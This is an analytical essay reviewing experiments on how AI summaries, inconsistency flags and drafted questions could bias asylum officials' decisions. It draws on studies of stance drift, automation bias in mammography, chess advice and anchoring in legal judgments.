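*Stance Drift* (Liu, Bien and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, on a related task. Each model received a debating proposition and a position on a five-point scale from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly", and wrote an argument for that position. In a fresh session, the same model then read the argument and picked the position it expressed. With default settings, no model recovered the original position more than 70% of the time. GPT-5.4 recovered it 59% of the time. Its rate was at least 98% for the two strong positions but only 15% for "agree" and 14% for "disagree", mostly because moderate views came out as strong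 ones. Asking GPT-5.4 to check its work and giving it more time to reason raised its overall rate to 77.5%.

This experiment tested writing and then reading, not summarizing a fixed document, so the percentages don't carry over to summaries. It may also be hard for anyone to write an argument that is recognizably "agree" and not "agree strongly". But the pattern would matter in an asylum file. Suppose the woman said in her statement that she thought her release was in March, and at the interview that it was perhaps April. If a summary drops both hedges, two guesses become a contradiction. Liu and colleagues measured the strength of opinions, so someone would still have to check whether models treat uncertain memories the same way.

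By contrast, *Left, Right, or Center?* (2026) reports that language models tend to pull political framing toward the center when they classify news and when they write headlines and summaries. It attributes much of this shift to safety training. So the kind of distortion seems to depend on the task as well as the model.

*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) compares texts that people wrote on contested topics with versions that language models produced from them. When a model's version reversed the writer's position, from "in favor" to "against" or the other way, the change was disproportionately likely to go in the direction of the model's own bias on the topic. Such reversals were also more common on topics where the model had a clear bias. This is the most worrying of the recent results, because small shifts add up across a caseload when they tend to go in the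 same direction.

### How far readers move

Alessa and colleagues followed up their measurements with a purchasing experiment. They picked cases where a summary had made a neutral or negative review positive, and recruited 70 people to read either the original reviews or the summaries. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports that those who read summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, against 52% for those who read the originals. The gap is 32 percentage points, so summary readers were about 60% more likely to say they would buy, not "32% more likely" as the university describes it.

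That is a very large effect, and it comes from deliberately extreme examples. In the four models with a published breakdown, about 4% of review summaries turned a neutral or negative review positive. If each of those raised purchases by 32 points, the average effect over all reviews would be a little over one point, and summaries that erred in the negative direction would offset some of it. The effect could still be large for someone whose own file is among the 4%.

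*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger, preregistered experiment with 2,004 American adults. Each participant saw a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Four results described benefits, four described harms and four were neutral. A control group saw only these results. The other four groups also saw a 100-word AI summary of them, which covered only the benefits or only the harms and appeared at the top or in the middle of the page.

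The benefit summaries made attitudes 0.38 points more favorable than in the control group on a six-point scale, and the harm summaries made them 0.40 points less favorable. Each shift is about a quarter of a standard deviation. The harm summaries also moved people's intentions and support for related policies by about 0.35 points each, while the benefit summaries had no statistically significant effect on either.

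The design comes close to the definition of decisive influence because it compares two assistants that worked from the same material with opposite biases. Their readers ended up 0.77 points apart, about half a standard deviation. The summaries contained only information from the results on the same page, so participants whose views moved either skipped some results or counted the same information twice, as in the models of correlation neglect. Xu and colleagues found no significant difference in how long the groups spent on the page, but the pages with summaries had more text, so people who saw them may have spent less time on the results.

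### From opinions to decisions on a case

We can use these results to roughly check the figure of 0.2 log-odds. In the threshold model, the officials' log-odds had a standard deviation of 1.5 across the caseload, so a shift of 0.2 is about 0.13 standard deviations. The search summaries moved attitudes about twice as far. If a summary moved officials by 0.26 standard deviations, it would change the decision in about 10% of those claims, and two summarizers with opposite biases would lead to different decisions in about 20%.

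This conversion is crude. Opinions about raw milk vary between people, while the strength of the evidence in the model varies between claims, and a shift in one may not behave like a shift in the other. Xu and colleagues also told the AI to be one-sided, whereas a summarizer slanted by accident would usually mention the other side. I think 0.2 is a plausible effect for a noticeably slanted summary, but probably too high for a typical one.

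The participants were also in a very different position from the official. Half of those in the search experiment finished in under five minutes, and nobody asked them to justify their answers. The official has to give reasons and meets the woman in person, and this accountability could make the official read more carefully. But the official's source is much longer than a page of search results, so the summary saves more work and there is more reason to rely on it.

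An asylum caseworker's knowledge of the subject might protect her to some extent. In the search experiment, benefit summaries had less effect on the attitudes of people who said they were familiar with the issue. But familiarity did not significantly change the effect of harm summaries on attitudes, and unfavorable summaries are the ones that could hurt an asylum claimant. Self-reported familiarity with food additives is also a poor substitute for years of deciding claims. An experiment in which caseworkers, doctors or judges decided real files from differently framed summaries would deserve more weight than any of these studies.

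### Does reading the source undo the effect?

The usual reply is that officials must read the whole file, so they will correct any slant in the summary. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, tested something close to this in a preregistered experiment with 278 American adults. Participants considered buying a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags for a friend. They rated each product on five-point scales three times, first after reading its description, then after reading either an AI summary or four customer reviews, and finally after reading the other. The researchers edited Amazon's real summaries by hand to make a positive and a negative version of each, covering the same features.

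By the study's estimates, a summary moved people's attitude to the product by about 0.9 points in the summary's direction if they read it before the reviews, but only 0.4 points if they read it afterwards. Negative summaries read first had the largest effect, about 1.5 points. Positive summaries had much less effect, perhaps because the product descriptions had already made people fairly favorable. The reviews had about the same effect whether people read them first or second. When the reviews and the summary disagreed, the reviews had roughly twice the effect.

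This partly supports the reply. People who read the source after the summary took it seriously and often changed their minds. Wang and colleagues conclude that only the reviews could displace a first impression, but the reviews may have weakened that impression without erasing it. Their test measured the change right after each source and did not directly compare final ratings. If the reviews had the same effect in either order, and the summary moved ratings half a point more when it came first, the final ratings in that group should also have been about half a point closer to the summary.

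The experiment also made correction unusually easy. Wang and colleagues showed every participant four short reviews, whereas an official has to choose to work through some 50 pages. The researchers cite evidence that people who see an AI summary in their search results are less likely to click on the links below it. Such neglect of the sources is the danger in Dall'Ara's model of inattentive readers.

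On this evidence, the official would do better to read the transcript before the summary. Moving the summary further down the same screen is a much weaker measure. In the search experiment, harm summaries in the middle of the page affected attitudes about a quarter of a point less than those at the top, but for benefit summaries the difference was not statistically significant. Placement had no detectable effect on intentions or policy support. However, reading the transcript first gives up most of the time that the summary was supposed to save.

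A related hope is that wording matters less to people who know more about the case. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, gave 198 students four choices between a safe option and a gamble. Two described the outcomes as gains, such as people saved, and two as losses. Before choosing, students could open as many as four cards with more details about the options. When they opened at most one card, they chose the safe option 69% of the time with gain wording and 49% with loss wording. When they opened more, there was no clear difference between the two wordings.

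The study can't show that reading more removed the framing effect. Students chose how many cards to open, so those who read more may already have been less sensitive to wording. Every student saw the gain scenarios first, and each topic appeared in only one wording, so fatigue or the topics themselves could explain part of the gap. The estimates are also imprecise. After four cards the gap was 6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −6 to 17, which overlaps with the interval of 8 to 30 for the group that read little.

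In the same study, Chandramouli and Gernand had more control over the language models, because they set how many cards each model could open. All six models were less sensitive to wording with two cards than with none, although the prompt format also changed. Going from two cards to four reduced this sensitivity further in four models and increased it in the other two. We can infer little about people from these results, but they matter if an agency hopes that giving its AI more of the file will make the AI's output less sensitive to the file's wording.

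### Do readers notice?

After each product, Wang and colleagues asked participants to rank the description, the reviews and the AI summary by how helpful they had been. Participants ranked the summary about as high as the description and well below the reviews. They ranked it above the reviews in 16% of cases, but it had moved their ratings more than the reviews had in about 28%. In about 28% of cases, they ranked the reviews higher even though the summary had moved their ratings more. They made the opposite mistake in about 5%.

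The analysis was exploratory, and helpfulness is not quite the same as influence. Someone might admit that a summary changed her mind and still find it less helpful than the reviews. People also had some awareness of what had influenced them, since their ranking matched the more influential source in about two thirds of cases. But their errors ran in the same direction as those in the experiments with biased algorithms and autocomplete.

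If this holds for officials, warning them to be skeptical of AI summaries may not help much. The participants already preferred the reviews, and several wrote that they trusted people over AI. Wang and colleagues suggest telling people afterwards which source had changed their views. An agency could borrow the experiment's method by asking officials to record a provisional view before opening the summary and their view again after reading it. Officials could then see how far the summary had shifted their views, and an auditor could check whether those shifts usually went against claimants.

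## Experiments on flags, highlights and recommendations

A flag seems a milder form of help than a summary because it gives the official the whole transcript and only suggests where to look. Engineers who study cockpits and control rooms have long compared machines that point things out with machines that recommend what to do, and much of their evidence favors those that only point. But experiments with people who read medical images suggest that readers can overlook what the machine has not marked.

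### Four stages of automation

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, propose a scheme for deciding which functions of a system to automate and how far. A machine can help at four stages, by gathering information, analyzing it, selecting a decision or carrying the decision out. In a hospital, for example, software might call attention to abnormal symptoms, combine them into a diagnosis, recommend a treatment or run the infusion pump. The degree of automation can also vary within each stage. At the decision stage, the software might offer the doctor several treatments to choose from, or pick one and proceed unless she vetoes it.

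Inconsistency flags belong to the first two stages, because the tool picks out passages and compares them. A summary is mostly analysis. Draft questions are harder to place. They recommend what the official should do next, which is a small decision, but not whether to grant the claim. An agency that uses AI to draft questions but not to reach the verdict is therefore still using it in part of the decision stage.

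The argument for limiting the machine to analysis is that it leaves people better prepared for the machine to fail. Someone who has to choose an action herself must understand the situation, and she can rely on that understanding if the machine fails. If the machine also chooses the action, she may not have that understanding when she needs it.

The main quantitative test of this argument is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation on the same task. Automation counted as greater if the help came at a later stage, covered more stages or went further within a stage. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the meta-analysis ranked the conditions within each experiment and used rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1. With more automation, performance tended to be better while the machine worked (average correlation 0.51)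 and worse when it broke down and people had to do the task by hand (−0.34). People also tended to understand less of what was going on (−0.29).

The trade-off looked much steeper in the six experiments that compared help with analyzing information to help with selecting an action, with correlations of 0.68 for normal operation and −0.90 for breakdowns. The meta-analysis therefore placed the critical boundary between analysis and action selection, and advised keeping people involved in choosing the action wherever a breakdown would be serious. Each increase in automation seemed to add some risk, even short of that boundary.

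Judging by the results listed for each experiment, only two of the six measured performance after a breakdown, so the −0.90 is based on very little data. Most of the 18 experiments used students. Jamieson and Skraaning consider the meta-analysis's selection criteria reasonable, but doubt that such data can predict how people will perform in any fairly complex system.

For the asylum official, the kind of failure matters more than these limits. In the experiments on breakdowns, the machine stopped working and people had to take over. A flagging tool can mark three passages and miss a fourth while appearing to work. Being able to take over doesn't help the official if she doesn't know she needs to.

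### Pointing and recommending in chess

Chess allows a direct comparison between the two kinds of help, because a computer can reliably identify the best move. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues had about 300 players from 55 countries, 36 of them titled masters, play full games. In some games, an AI revealed the best move at certain critical moments. In others, it marked such moments as important but suggested no move. In the rest, players had no help.

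Both kinds of help improved play compared with playing alone. Revealing the best move improved play on that move more than a warning did. But on the moves that followed, players who had just been shown the best move made more mistakes and took longer to decide. Warnings had no such drawback. They made players slow down and think, and players also played better afterwards. Expert players got over 70% of the benefit of a recommended move from the warning alone, while weaker players gained less from warnings and often needed more explicit help.

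This supports the idea that pointing out what to check is safer than recommending a decision. By analogy, an experienced caseworker might do better with a note to check the release dates than with a note to refuse the claim, and might also think harder about the rest of the file. A trainee might not know what to do with the note about the dates.

However, the AI's signals in this experiment were highly accurate. Poulidis and colleagues were studying the downsides of good advice, so their comparison of the two signals doesn't show what happens when players come to expect a warning and the AI misses the turning point of the game.

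### What people miss when nothing is marked

Early evidence on missed warnings came from simulated flying. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes an experiment in which the psychologist Linda Skitka and two colleagues gave half of 80 student volunteers a computerized aid. When the aid failed, its users responded far less often than the students who relied only on their instruments. *Automation*, an account of research on the same question, compares performance on the same events with and without an aid and concludes that the aid itself, rather than general complacency, caused people to miss problems. The aid modestly improved performance on all the events where it made no error.

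Mammography is a closer parallel to reading a file. Software marks areas of a breast X-ray that may be abnormal, and a trained reader decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004), Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues gave 20 British readers 60 cases with the software's marks. Half of the women had cancer, and the researchers chose many of these cases because the software had missed the cancer. They then gave the same 60 cases to 19 similar readers without the marks. The table gives the share of correct decisions.

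| Case | With the software | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marks only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, no marks | 21% | 46% |
| Healthy, some marks | 92% | 87% |
| Healthy, no marks | 94% | 88% |

Readers with the software missed 79% of the unmarked cancers, compared with 54% for readers without it. Six of the 30 cancers were probably invisible on the X-rays. Without those six, the miss rates for unmarked cancers were 67% with the software and 46% without it.

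Alberdi and colleagues could not assign readers to the two groups at random, because they designed the second study only after the first had produced surprisingly poor results. The readers with the software also recalled fewer women in every category, including women whose cancers were correctly marked. These readers may have been more reluctant to recall anyone, which would have affected the difficult, unmarked cancers most. Some of the gap could therefore come from which readers were in each group.

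A newer experiment avoids that problem by testing the same people twice. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, had ten readers from the British screening program, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI and then again six weeks later with it. For the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. For the 14 healthy women whom the AI wrongly flagged, readers correctly cleared 21% without the AI and 39% with it. So the readers seemed able to dismiss many wrong flags, while missing flags led them to overlook many cancers.

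All the readers used the AI in the second round, so both changes could also have happened because they had become less willing to recall anybody by then. Eye-tracking gives some separate evidence that they searched less with the AI. On the cancers that the AI missed, their eyes settled on 0.44 points per second with the AI and 0.47 without it, a small but statistically significant drop.

In the rough units used for the summary experiments, detection fell by about 0.5 standard deviations in the older study (excluding the invisible cancers) and 0.8 in the newer one. A tool's failure to flag an important passage could therefore have four to six times the effect of one of the three shifts in the threshold model. But the researchers filled their test sets with cases on which the software had failed. In an ordinary caseload, this effect would arise only in files where the tool had missed something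 important.

One of two possible mechanisms is that people search less outside the marks. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues tracked the eyes of 12 radiologists who read 150 mammograms with and without AI. With AI, the radiologists' gaze covered 9.5% of the breast instead of 11.1%, and they spent 5.4 seconds instead of 4.4 looking at the area of the lesion. Total reading time barely changed. The radiologists also got better at telling cancers from healthy cases, so the shift of attention was useful on average. It would presumably hurt when the cancer lies outside the marks.

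Alberdi and colleagues also consider a second mechanism, in which a reader sees something odd but takes the absence of a mark as a sign that it is harmless. This inference can be reasonable. Suppose a tool flags something in 90% of files with a serious contradiction and in 30% of files without one. A file without a serious contradiction is then seven times as likely to have no flags as a file with one, and an official who relaxes when she sees no flags will usually be right. She will be wrong in exactly the cases the tool misses. Requiring her to read every page would address the first mechanism but not this one, because she could read the crucial sentence and still discount it.

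The readers judged the software's performance poorly. In the trial from which Alberdi and colleagues recruited their first group, the software had missed at most about a third of the cancers in each set. In their own test, it missed two thirds. Only ten of the 20 readers returned the final questionnaire, but four of those thought the software had missed the same proportion as before. Five found the marks more useful than in the earlier trial, because there seemed to be fewer distracting ones.

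### Wrong flags and wrong recommendations

Wrong flags are sometimes harder to dismiss than they were for the British readers. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports an experiment with nine readers of brain scans. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%. Among moderately experienced readers it fell from 60% to 47%, and among very experienced readers it stayed at 63%. Each figure comes from only 30 readings, but the pattern fits the chess result that expertise helps people make good use of a pointer.

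Expertise gives less protection when the AI recommends an answer. *Augmentation or erosion* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion after seeing a category that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers, from 81% to 25% among moderately experienced ones, and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

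Those drops of 37 to 60 points are larger than the drops for missing marks, as expected from the boundary in the meta-analysis. The comparison is loose because giving the right category is a different task from deciding whom to recall. Radiologists in a Milan study, reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*, followed deliberately wrong AI advice in only about a third of cases. The evidence suggests that a recommendation can do more damage than a flag, but it doesn't show that flags are harmless.

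### Advice that people use too little

Other research finds that people give AI too little weight. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) paid participants to judge whether statements were true or false, with the help of an AI's estimate of the probability that each was true. The estimates were well calibrated, so someone who followed an estimate of 95% would be right 95% of the time. When the AI was confident that a statement was true or false, participants were right significantly less often than if they had followed it. At least 7.7% of their mistakes came from poorly combining the AI's estimate with what they already believed.

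Agarwal and colleagues found that participants gave the AI's estimates about the right weight but were overconfident in their own information. Participants also made less effort when the AI was confident, but this only slightly affected the quality of the information they gathered themselves. This is evidence against the idea that any help from a confident AI makes people stop thinking. In another chess experiment, weaker players in particular did worse because they kept their own first evaluation of a position instead of following good advice.

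Professionals can also be skeptical of an AI's opinion. British and other European screening programs commonly use two readers for each mammogram. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compares second readers when the first reader was an AI and when it was a person. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds that the final decision was right were about twice as high if that opinion came from the AI. The second readers also dismissed a few of the AI's correct findings. Final accuracy was lower with the AI (80.8%) than with a human first reader (85.0%) because the AI raised more false alarms at the threshold the researchers chose.

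These results are reassuring about an asylum tool that scores a claimant's credibility, because many officials would probably trust their own impression over the score. They are less reassuring about flags. An official can resist an opinion she disagrees with, but a missing flag gives her nothing to disagree with. Overconfidence in her own information could also make the flags more influential. If they determine which pages she reads closely, the impression she gets from those pages will feel like her own, and she may give it more weight than she would give an AI's verdict. Agarwal and colleagues did not test this, since their AI gave an overall estimate and did not direct anyone's search.

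### Flags that improve results overall

The best evidence for AI marks comes from actual screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized Swedish trial of about 106,000 women. Radiologists with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, against 73.8% for the standard procedure of two radiologists without AI. Radiologists correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups. Cancers found between screenings were somewhat rarer with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76), but the difference could be due to chance.

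The trial doesn't isolate the effect of the marks. According to Lund University, the AI also gave each examination a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it. Some of the benefit may come from sending the riskiest cases to two people. But the system as a whole found more cancers without raising more false alarms, despite any harm from missing marks. Marks don't always have this effect. *Improved Cancer Detection Using Artificial Intelligence* cites a 2015 American study of an older generation of software. That study, with 271 radiologists and more than 300,000 patients, found no benefit and a significant loss of sensitivity.

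An AI tool can do large harm in the cases it misses and still benefit patients overall. Suppose an AI misses one cancer in ten, and each miss makes the radiologist 32 percentage points less likely to find the cancer, as in the British experiment. Patients as a group break even if correct marks raise detection of the other nine cancers by about 3.6 percentage points. An accurate tool can easily do that, but the women whose cancers it misses would still have been better off without it.

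The average result is a good reason to use such a tool for screening. It's a weaker reason if the tool consistently misses the same kind of case, because the same kind of person is then harmed each time. In the earlier British trial, the software had no significant effect on average accuracy, yet readers changed their decision between the two conditions about 28% of the time. Much of this may have been ordinary inconsistency, but it illustrates that many individual decisions can change even when average accuracy doesn't change significantly.

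### A missing flag in the asylum file

In the woman's file, the tool flags the two release dates but not her remark about losing count of the days in a windowless cell. The omission isn't strictly a malfunction, because the remark is not an inconsistency.

The official turns to the two flagged passages and reads them closely. If she behaves like the radiologists in Gommers and colleagues' eye-tracking study, she spends more time on those passages and covers less of the rest of the file. In mammography, this mostly affects efficiency, because readers are looking for only one kind of thing. But an asylum file contains both damaging and supporting passages, and a tool that flags only the damaging ones draws attention away from the others, so it can steer outcomes against claimants even if every flag is correct.

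The mammography figures give a very rough idea of the size of the effect. The closest match is the visible cancers where the software had put marks only in the wrong place. Readers found 67% of these without the software and 55% with it. If the same held for remarks in transcripts, 12 more out of every 100 officials with a file like the woman's would overlook the explanation because the tool had flagged something else. Transcripts are very different from X-rays, so the true number could be much higher or lower.

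If the tool fails to flag a contradiction, the official may never notice it, which helps the woman whether or not her account is true. But if the official notices it after the interview, while writing the decision, the woman has lost her chance to explain it.

A wrong flag is easier to catch than a missing one because it points to specific passages. The official can open the page and see that the two passages don't conflict, and the woman's lawyer can do the same if the refusal letter relies on them. To discover a missing flag, somebody has to read the pages the tool was supposed to save them from reading. The summary may make the official less likely to do that. If it also leaves out the windowless cell, the official could mistake one model's omission for two separate signs that the file holds nothing more of interest.

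The difference is just as large for an auditor. Suppose files run to 50 pages and contain five flags each, one flag in ten is wrong, and the tool misses an important passage in one file out of 20. An auditor who checks flags will find a wrong one after looking up about ten short references. To find one missed passage, she has to read about 1,000 pages without the flags, since they might lead her to overlook the same passages as the official. In cancer screening, researchers can count many of the missed tumors because they eventually cause symptoms, but nothing similar reveals a wrongly refused asylum claim.

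The official also cannot rely on noticing the effect in herself. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, the breast radiologist Pesapane writes, "Fatigue announces itself; automation bias does not." He suggests, among other things, that radiologists record every disagreement with the AI. This would provide useful evidence about wrong flags, but it would reveal a missing flag only when the radiologist had found the problem anyway.

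He also advises readers to form their own view before opening the AI's output. In laboratory experiments on visual search, people who searched an image before they saw the computer's marks missed fewer targets than people who saw both at once, and did not raise more false alarms. But telling people to look for themselves first may not be enough. Alberdi and colleagues gave their readers the same instructions as in the earlier trial, which included looking at the films in the normal way first. An agency could enforce the order by having its software hide the flags until the official has recorded the passages she considers important.

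Warnings about the tool's fallibility have had mixed results. In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, a mild message had no effect on overreliance, while a stronger one reduced it. Making the tool flag more passages would also reduce misses, but it would slow readers down. In the British eye-tracking study, median reading time rose from 25 seconds for cases without marks to 34 seconds for cases with four or more, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*.

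An asylum agency might do better to have the tool flag supporting passages as well as contradictions. The agency could test this using the method of the mammography studies. It would take old files in which experts have already identified the important passages, include some where the tool misses one, and compare how often officials find those passages with and without the flags.

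## Experiments on anchors and on who writes the questions

A flag shows the official where to look, but a drafted label or question also gives her words to start from. If the AI drafts a question asking why the woman "changed" the date of her release, the official reads that wording before she has thought of her own. Psychologists have studied how such starting points influence people for fifty years, mostly using numbers as the starting points. They have also shown that the wording of a question can change the answer, but few experiments have tested AI-drafted questions.

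### How to measure the pull of a number

In the usual design, people first say whether some quantity is higher or lower than a given number, and then make their own estimate. Half of them get a high number and half a low one. Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, in *Anchoring effect*, describe the best-known example, in which Tversky and Kahneman asked about the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. A wheel of fortune had supposedly picked the number for the first question. People who got 65% estimated 45% on average, and people who got 10% estimated 25%.

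The anchoring index divides the gap between the two groups' estimates by the gap between the two anchors:

$$\frac{45 - 25}{65 - 10} \approx 36\%.$$

The anchoring index is zero if people ignore the anchor and 100% if they adopt it outright. A high index isn't necessarily bad, since people also move towards an anchor when it is good advice. Researchers often use random numbers as anchors because nobody has a good reason to follow them.

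### Sentences that followed the dice

Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006), in *Playing dice with criminal sentences*, ran three such experiments with German legal professionals, who read a case file and chose a sentence. In the first, about a rape, they imagined a journalist phoning to ask whether the sentence would be higher or lower than either one year or three years. The other two were about a woman caught shoplifting for the twelfth time. In the second, judges and prosecutors with an average of 13 years' experience saw a prosecutor's demand and read that it was random. In the third, the loaded-dice experiment that Requarth cites, junior lawyers rolled the dice that set the demand.

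| Source of the number | Participants | Anchors (months) | Average sentences (months) | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journalist's question | 42 | 12 and 36 | 25 and 33 | 33% |
| Random demand | 39 | 3 and 9 | 4 and 6 | 33% |
| Dice | 52 | 3 and 9 | 5 and 8 | 50% |

The averages for the random demand come from The Decision Lab's *Does Anchoring Work In The Courtroom?*, and those for the dice come from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, as quoted by Quotewise. Because the dice averages are small and rounded to whole months, the true index for the dice could be anywhere from 33% to 67%.

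Englich (2006), in *Blind or Biased?*, reports that 79% of the junior lawyers called the dice roll irrelevant to their decision. But about one in five did not, and each anchor had only about 20 to 26 participants. Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie (2015), in *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?*, point out that asking a judge to roll dice is strange and may have made the study hard to take seriously.

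Their own experiments use less bizarre distractions. In one, American administrative law judges set damages for a secretary whose supervisor had abused her with racial epithets and fired her when she complained. The judges' median award was $6,250 when she testified only that she had seen a similar case on a "court TV show", and $50,000 when she added that the plaintiff on the show had won $415,300. Asking judges to explain their decisions did not reduce the effect, although other research has found that having to give reasons helps. The duty to write a reasoned decision may therefore protect an asylum official from such influence less than one would hope.

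### How well anchoring has replicated

Anchoring held up unusually well in psychology's replication crisis. Imhoff and Nickolaus (2021), in *Combined Anchoring*, cite a large replication project from 2014 that found effects two to three times as large as those in the original studies. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* pools 2,601 results from many fields and finds an average effect of 0.83 standard deviations, which stays large after a correction for publication bias (journals' tendency to publish positive results). But Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2020), in *Anchoring in Economics*, note that early studies of what people would pay for goods found strong effects, while later ones found weaker and less consistent ones.

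*Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, by Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, combined 29 studies of legal judgments, covering 8,549 participants, about a quarter of them lawyers, judges or law students. An anchor moved judgments by 0.58 standard deviations compared with no anchor, and high and low anchors produced judgments 0.91 standard deviations apart. Correcting for publication bias reduced these figures to 0.40 and 0.62. Professionals were slightly less susceptible than laypeople, but the difference could be due to chance.

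The evidence for anchoring is weakest when the numbers are plainly irrelevant. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* reports reduced or null effects for random numbers and for numbers that people happen to see. Imhoff and Nickolaus say that the irrelevant anchors in a 2015 paper about sentencing had no effect, while Bystranowski and colleagues calculate an effect of 0.74 standard deviations from one of the paper's comparisons. The effect of plausible suggestions is much better established than the effect in the famous dice experiment, and an AI's suggestions are usually plausible.

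The corrected effect of 0.40 standard deviations is as large as all three shifts in the threshold model combined, but it overestimates the effect of most subtasks. More than half of the comparisons in the legal meta-analysis used demands or offers by one of the parties, such as a prosecutor's proposed sentence, which state a conclusion in a way that a subtask doesn't. An asylum decision is also a yes or a no, so an official can't move it slightly towards the AI's view, as a judge can move a prison sentence by a few months.

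The way software presents a suggestion could matter too. Many experiments make people judge whether the anchor is too high or too low before they answer, and Imhoff and Nickolaus note that the anchoring effect can disappear without this comparison. A tool that makes an official accept or reject each suggestion would require a similar comparison. However, Bystranowski and colleagues found no reliable difference between experiments with and without the comparison, so removing the accept-or-reject step might do little to reduce anchoring.

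### When two anchors pull in opposite directions

Judges hear sentencing demands from both the prosecution and the defense. Imhoff and Nickolaus gave 475 German law students a detailed manslaughter file with demands from both sides. When the defense asked for 75 months, raising the prosecution's demand from 105 months to 153 raised the average sentence from 89 months to 103, an index of 28%. The order of the two demands made no detectable difference, whereas in the shopping experiment a summary had more effect if people read it before the reviews. The students could look back at both demands, though. Some of the demands' effect may also have been reasonable deference to other lawyers.

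In this experiment, opposing demands balanced out on average. Demands of 153 and 27 months produced almost the same average sentence as demands of 105 and 75, which have the same midpoint. But the standard deviation of the sentences was 31 months with the wider pair and 14 with the narrower one. Imhoff and Nickolaus infer that some students followed one side and some the other, instead of everyone settling in the middle. If an agency added a second AI with the opposite bias to the first, the two could similarly leave the overall grant rate unchanged while making each claim depend more on which assistant the official happened to find convincing.

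### AI labels as anchors

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested a task closer to office work. In their preregistered experiment, 410 crowdworkers labeled excerpts from community conversations in New York and Boston. In the main part, five people read each of 200 excerpts about Covid-19 and chose from 20 labels, such as "Mistrust or Skepticism". Some saw labels suggested by GPT-4, and others saw no suggestions.

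Without seeing GPT-4's suggested labels, a majority of the five people agreed with 40% of them. When people saw the suggestions, a majority agreed with 81% to 87%, depending on how the screen presented them. Agreement stayed in this range when people were told that the suggestions came from an AI. The share of GPT-4's labels that all five people chose rose from 8% to as much as 38%, with the highest share when the software had already highlighted the labels.

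Majority voting exaggerates how far each person moved. If all the workers and labels were alike, raising each person's chance of accepting a label from 45% to about 70% would be enough to produce these majorities. That is still a large change, and it affected the findings. Unaided majorities found only four excerpts in which someone based a vaccine decision on data, while majorities with GPT-4's suggestions found 19. A researcher could have drawn quite different conclusions about why people got vaccinated.

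Accepting more suggestions is not overreliance if the suggestions are good. The labels were subjective, and Schroeder and colleagues had no independent way to establish the right ones. The suggestions may have helped some workers notice a theme they would otherwise have missed. Workers failed simple comprehension checks no more often with the suggestions than without them, so they had not just stopped reading. But the experiment shows a kind of decisive influence, since the same excerpts and rules led to different majority answers.

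It also shows how auditors can overestimate an AI's accuracy. When Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 against the majority answers of people who hadn't seen its suggestions, it got 0.47 on a standard measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. It got 0.79 when they scored it against people who had seen them. An asylum agency could make the same mistake if it measured its flagging tool by how often officials agreed with the flags, because the tool would have helped to produce that agreement.

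The suggestions didn't save time either. Workers took 54 seconds per excerpt without them and between 66 and 79 seconds with them, although part of the increase came from an extra question about how useful GPT-4's suggestions were. Workers felt more confident with the suggestions. Domain experts might resist the suggestions more than crowdworkers did, and no one's safety depended on the answers in this experiment.

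### How questions shape answers

A question can influence the person who considers it even when the answer is obvious. In another experiment that Rachlinski and colleagues describe, American federal magistrate judges set damages for a badly injured man. Half of them first ruled on a motion to dismiss the case on the ground that it was worth less than $75,000, the minimum for a federal court. Nearly all of them denied the motion. Judges who had ruled on the motion awarded $882,000 on average, compared with $1,249,000 from those who had not. An AI-drafted question could affect the official in a similar way before she puts it to the claimant.

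A question's wording also affects how people answer it. In 1974, Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed 45 students films of car accidents and asked how fast the cars were going. The average estimate was about 41 miles per hour when the question used the verb "smashed" and about 32 when it used "contacted". In a second experiment, they asked 150 students, a week after they watched a film of an accident, whether there had been any broken glass. There had not, but 16 of the 50 students who had read "smashed" said yes, compared with seven of the 50 who had read "hit".

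A person's memory of her own arrest is probably more reliable than a student's memory of a short film, but the dates and durations that asylum officials compare are the kind of detail people are unsure about. The woman could give different answers to "How long after the demonstration did they release you?" and "Was it March or April?", and the official could later read the difference as a contradiction.

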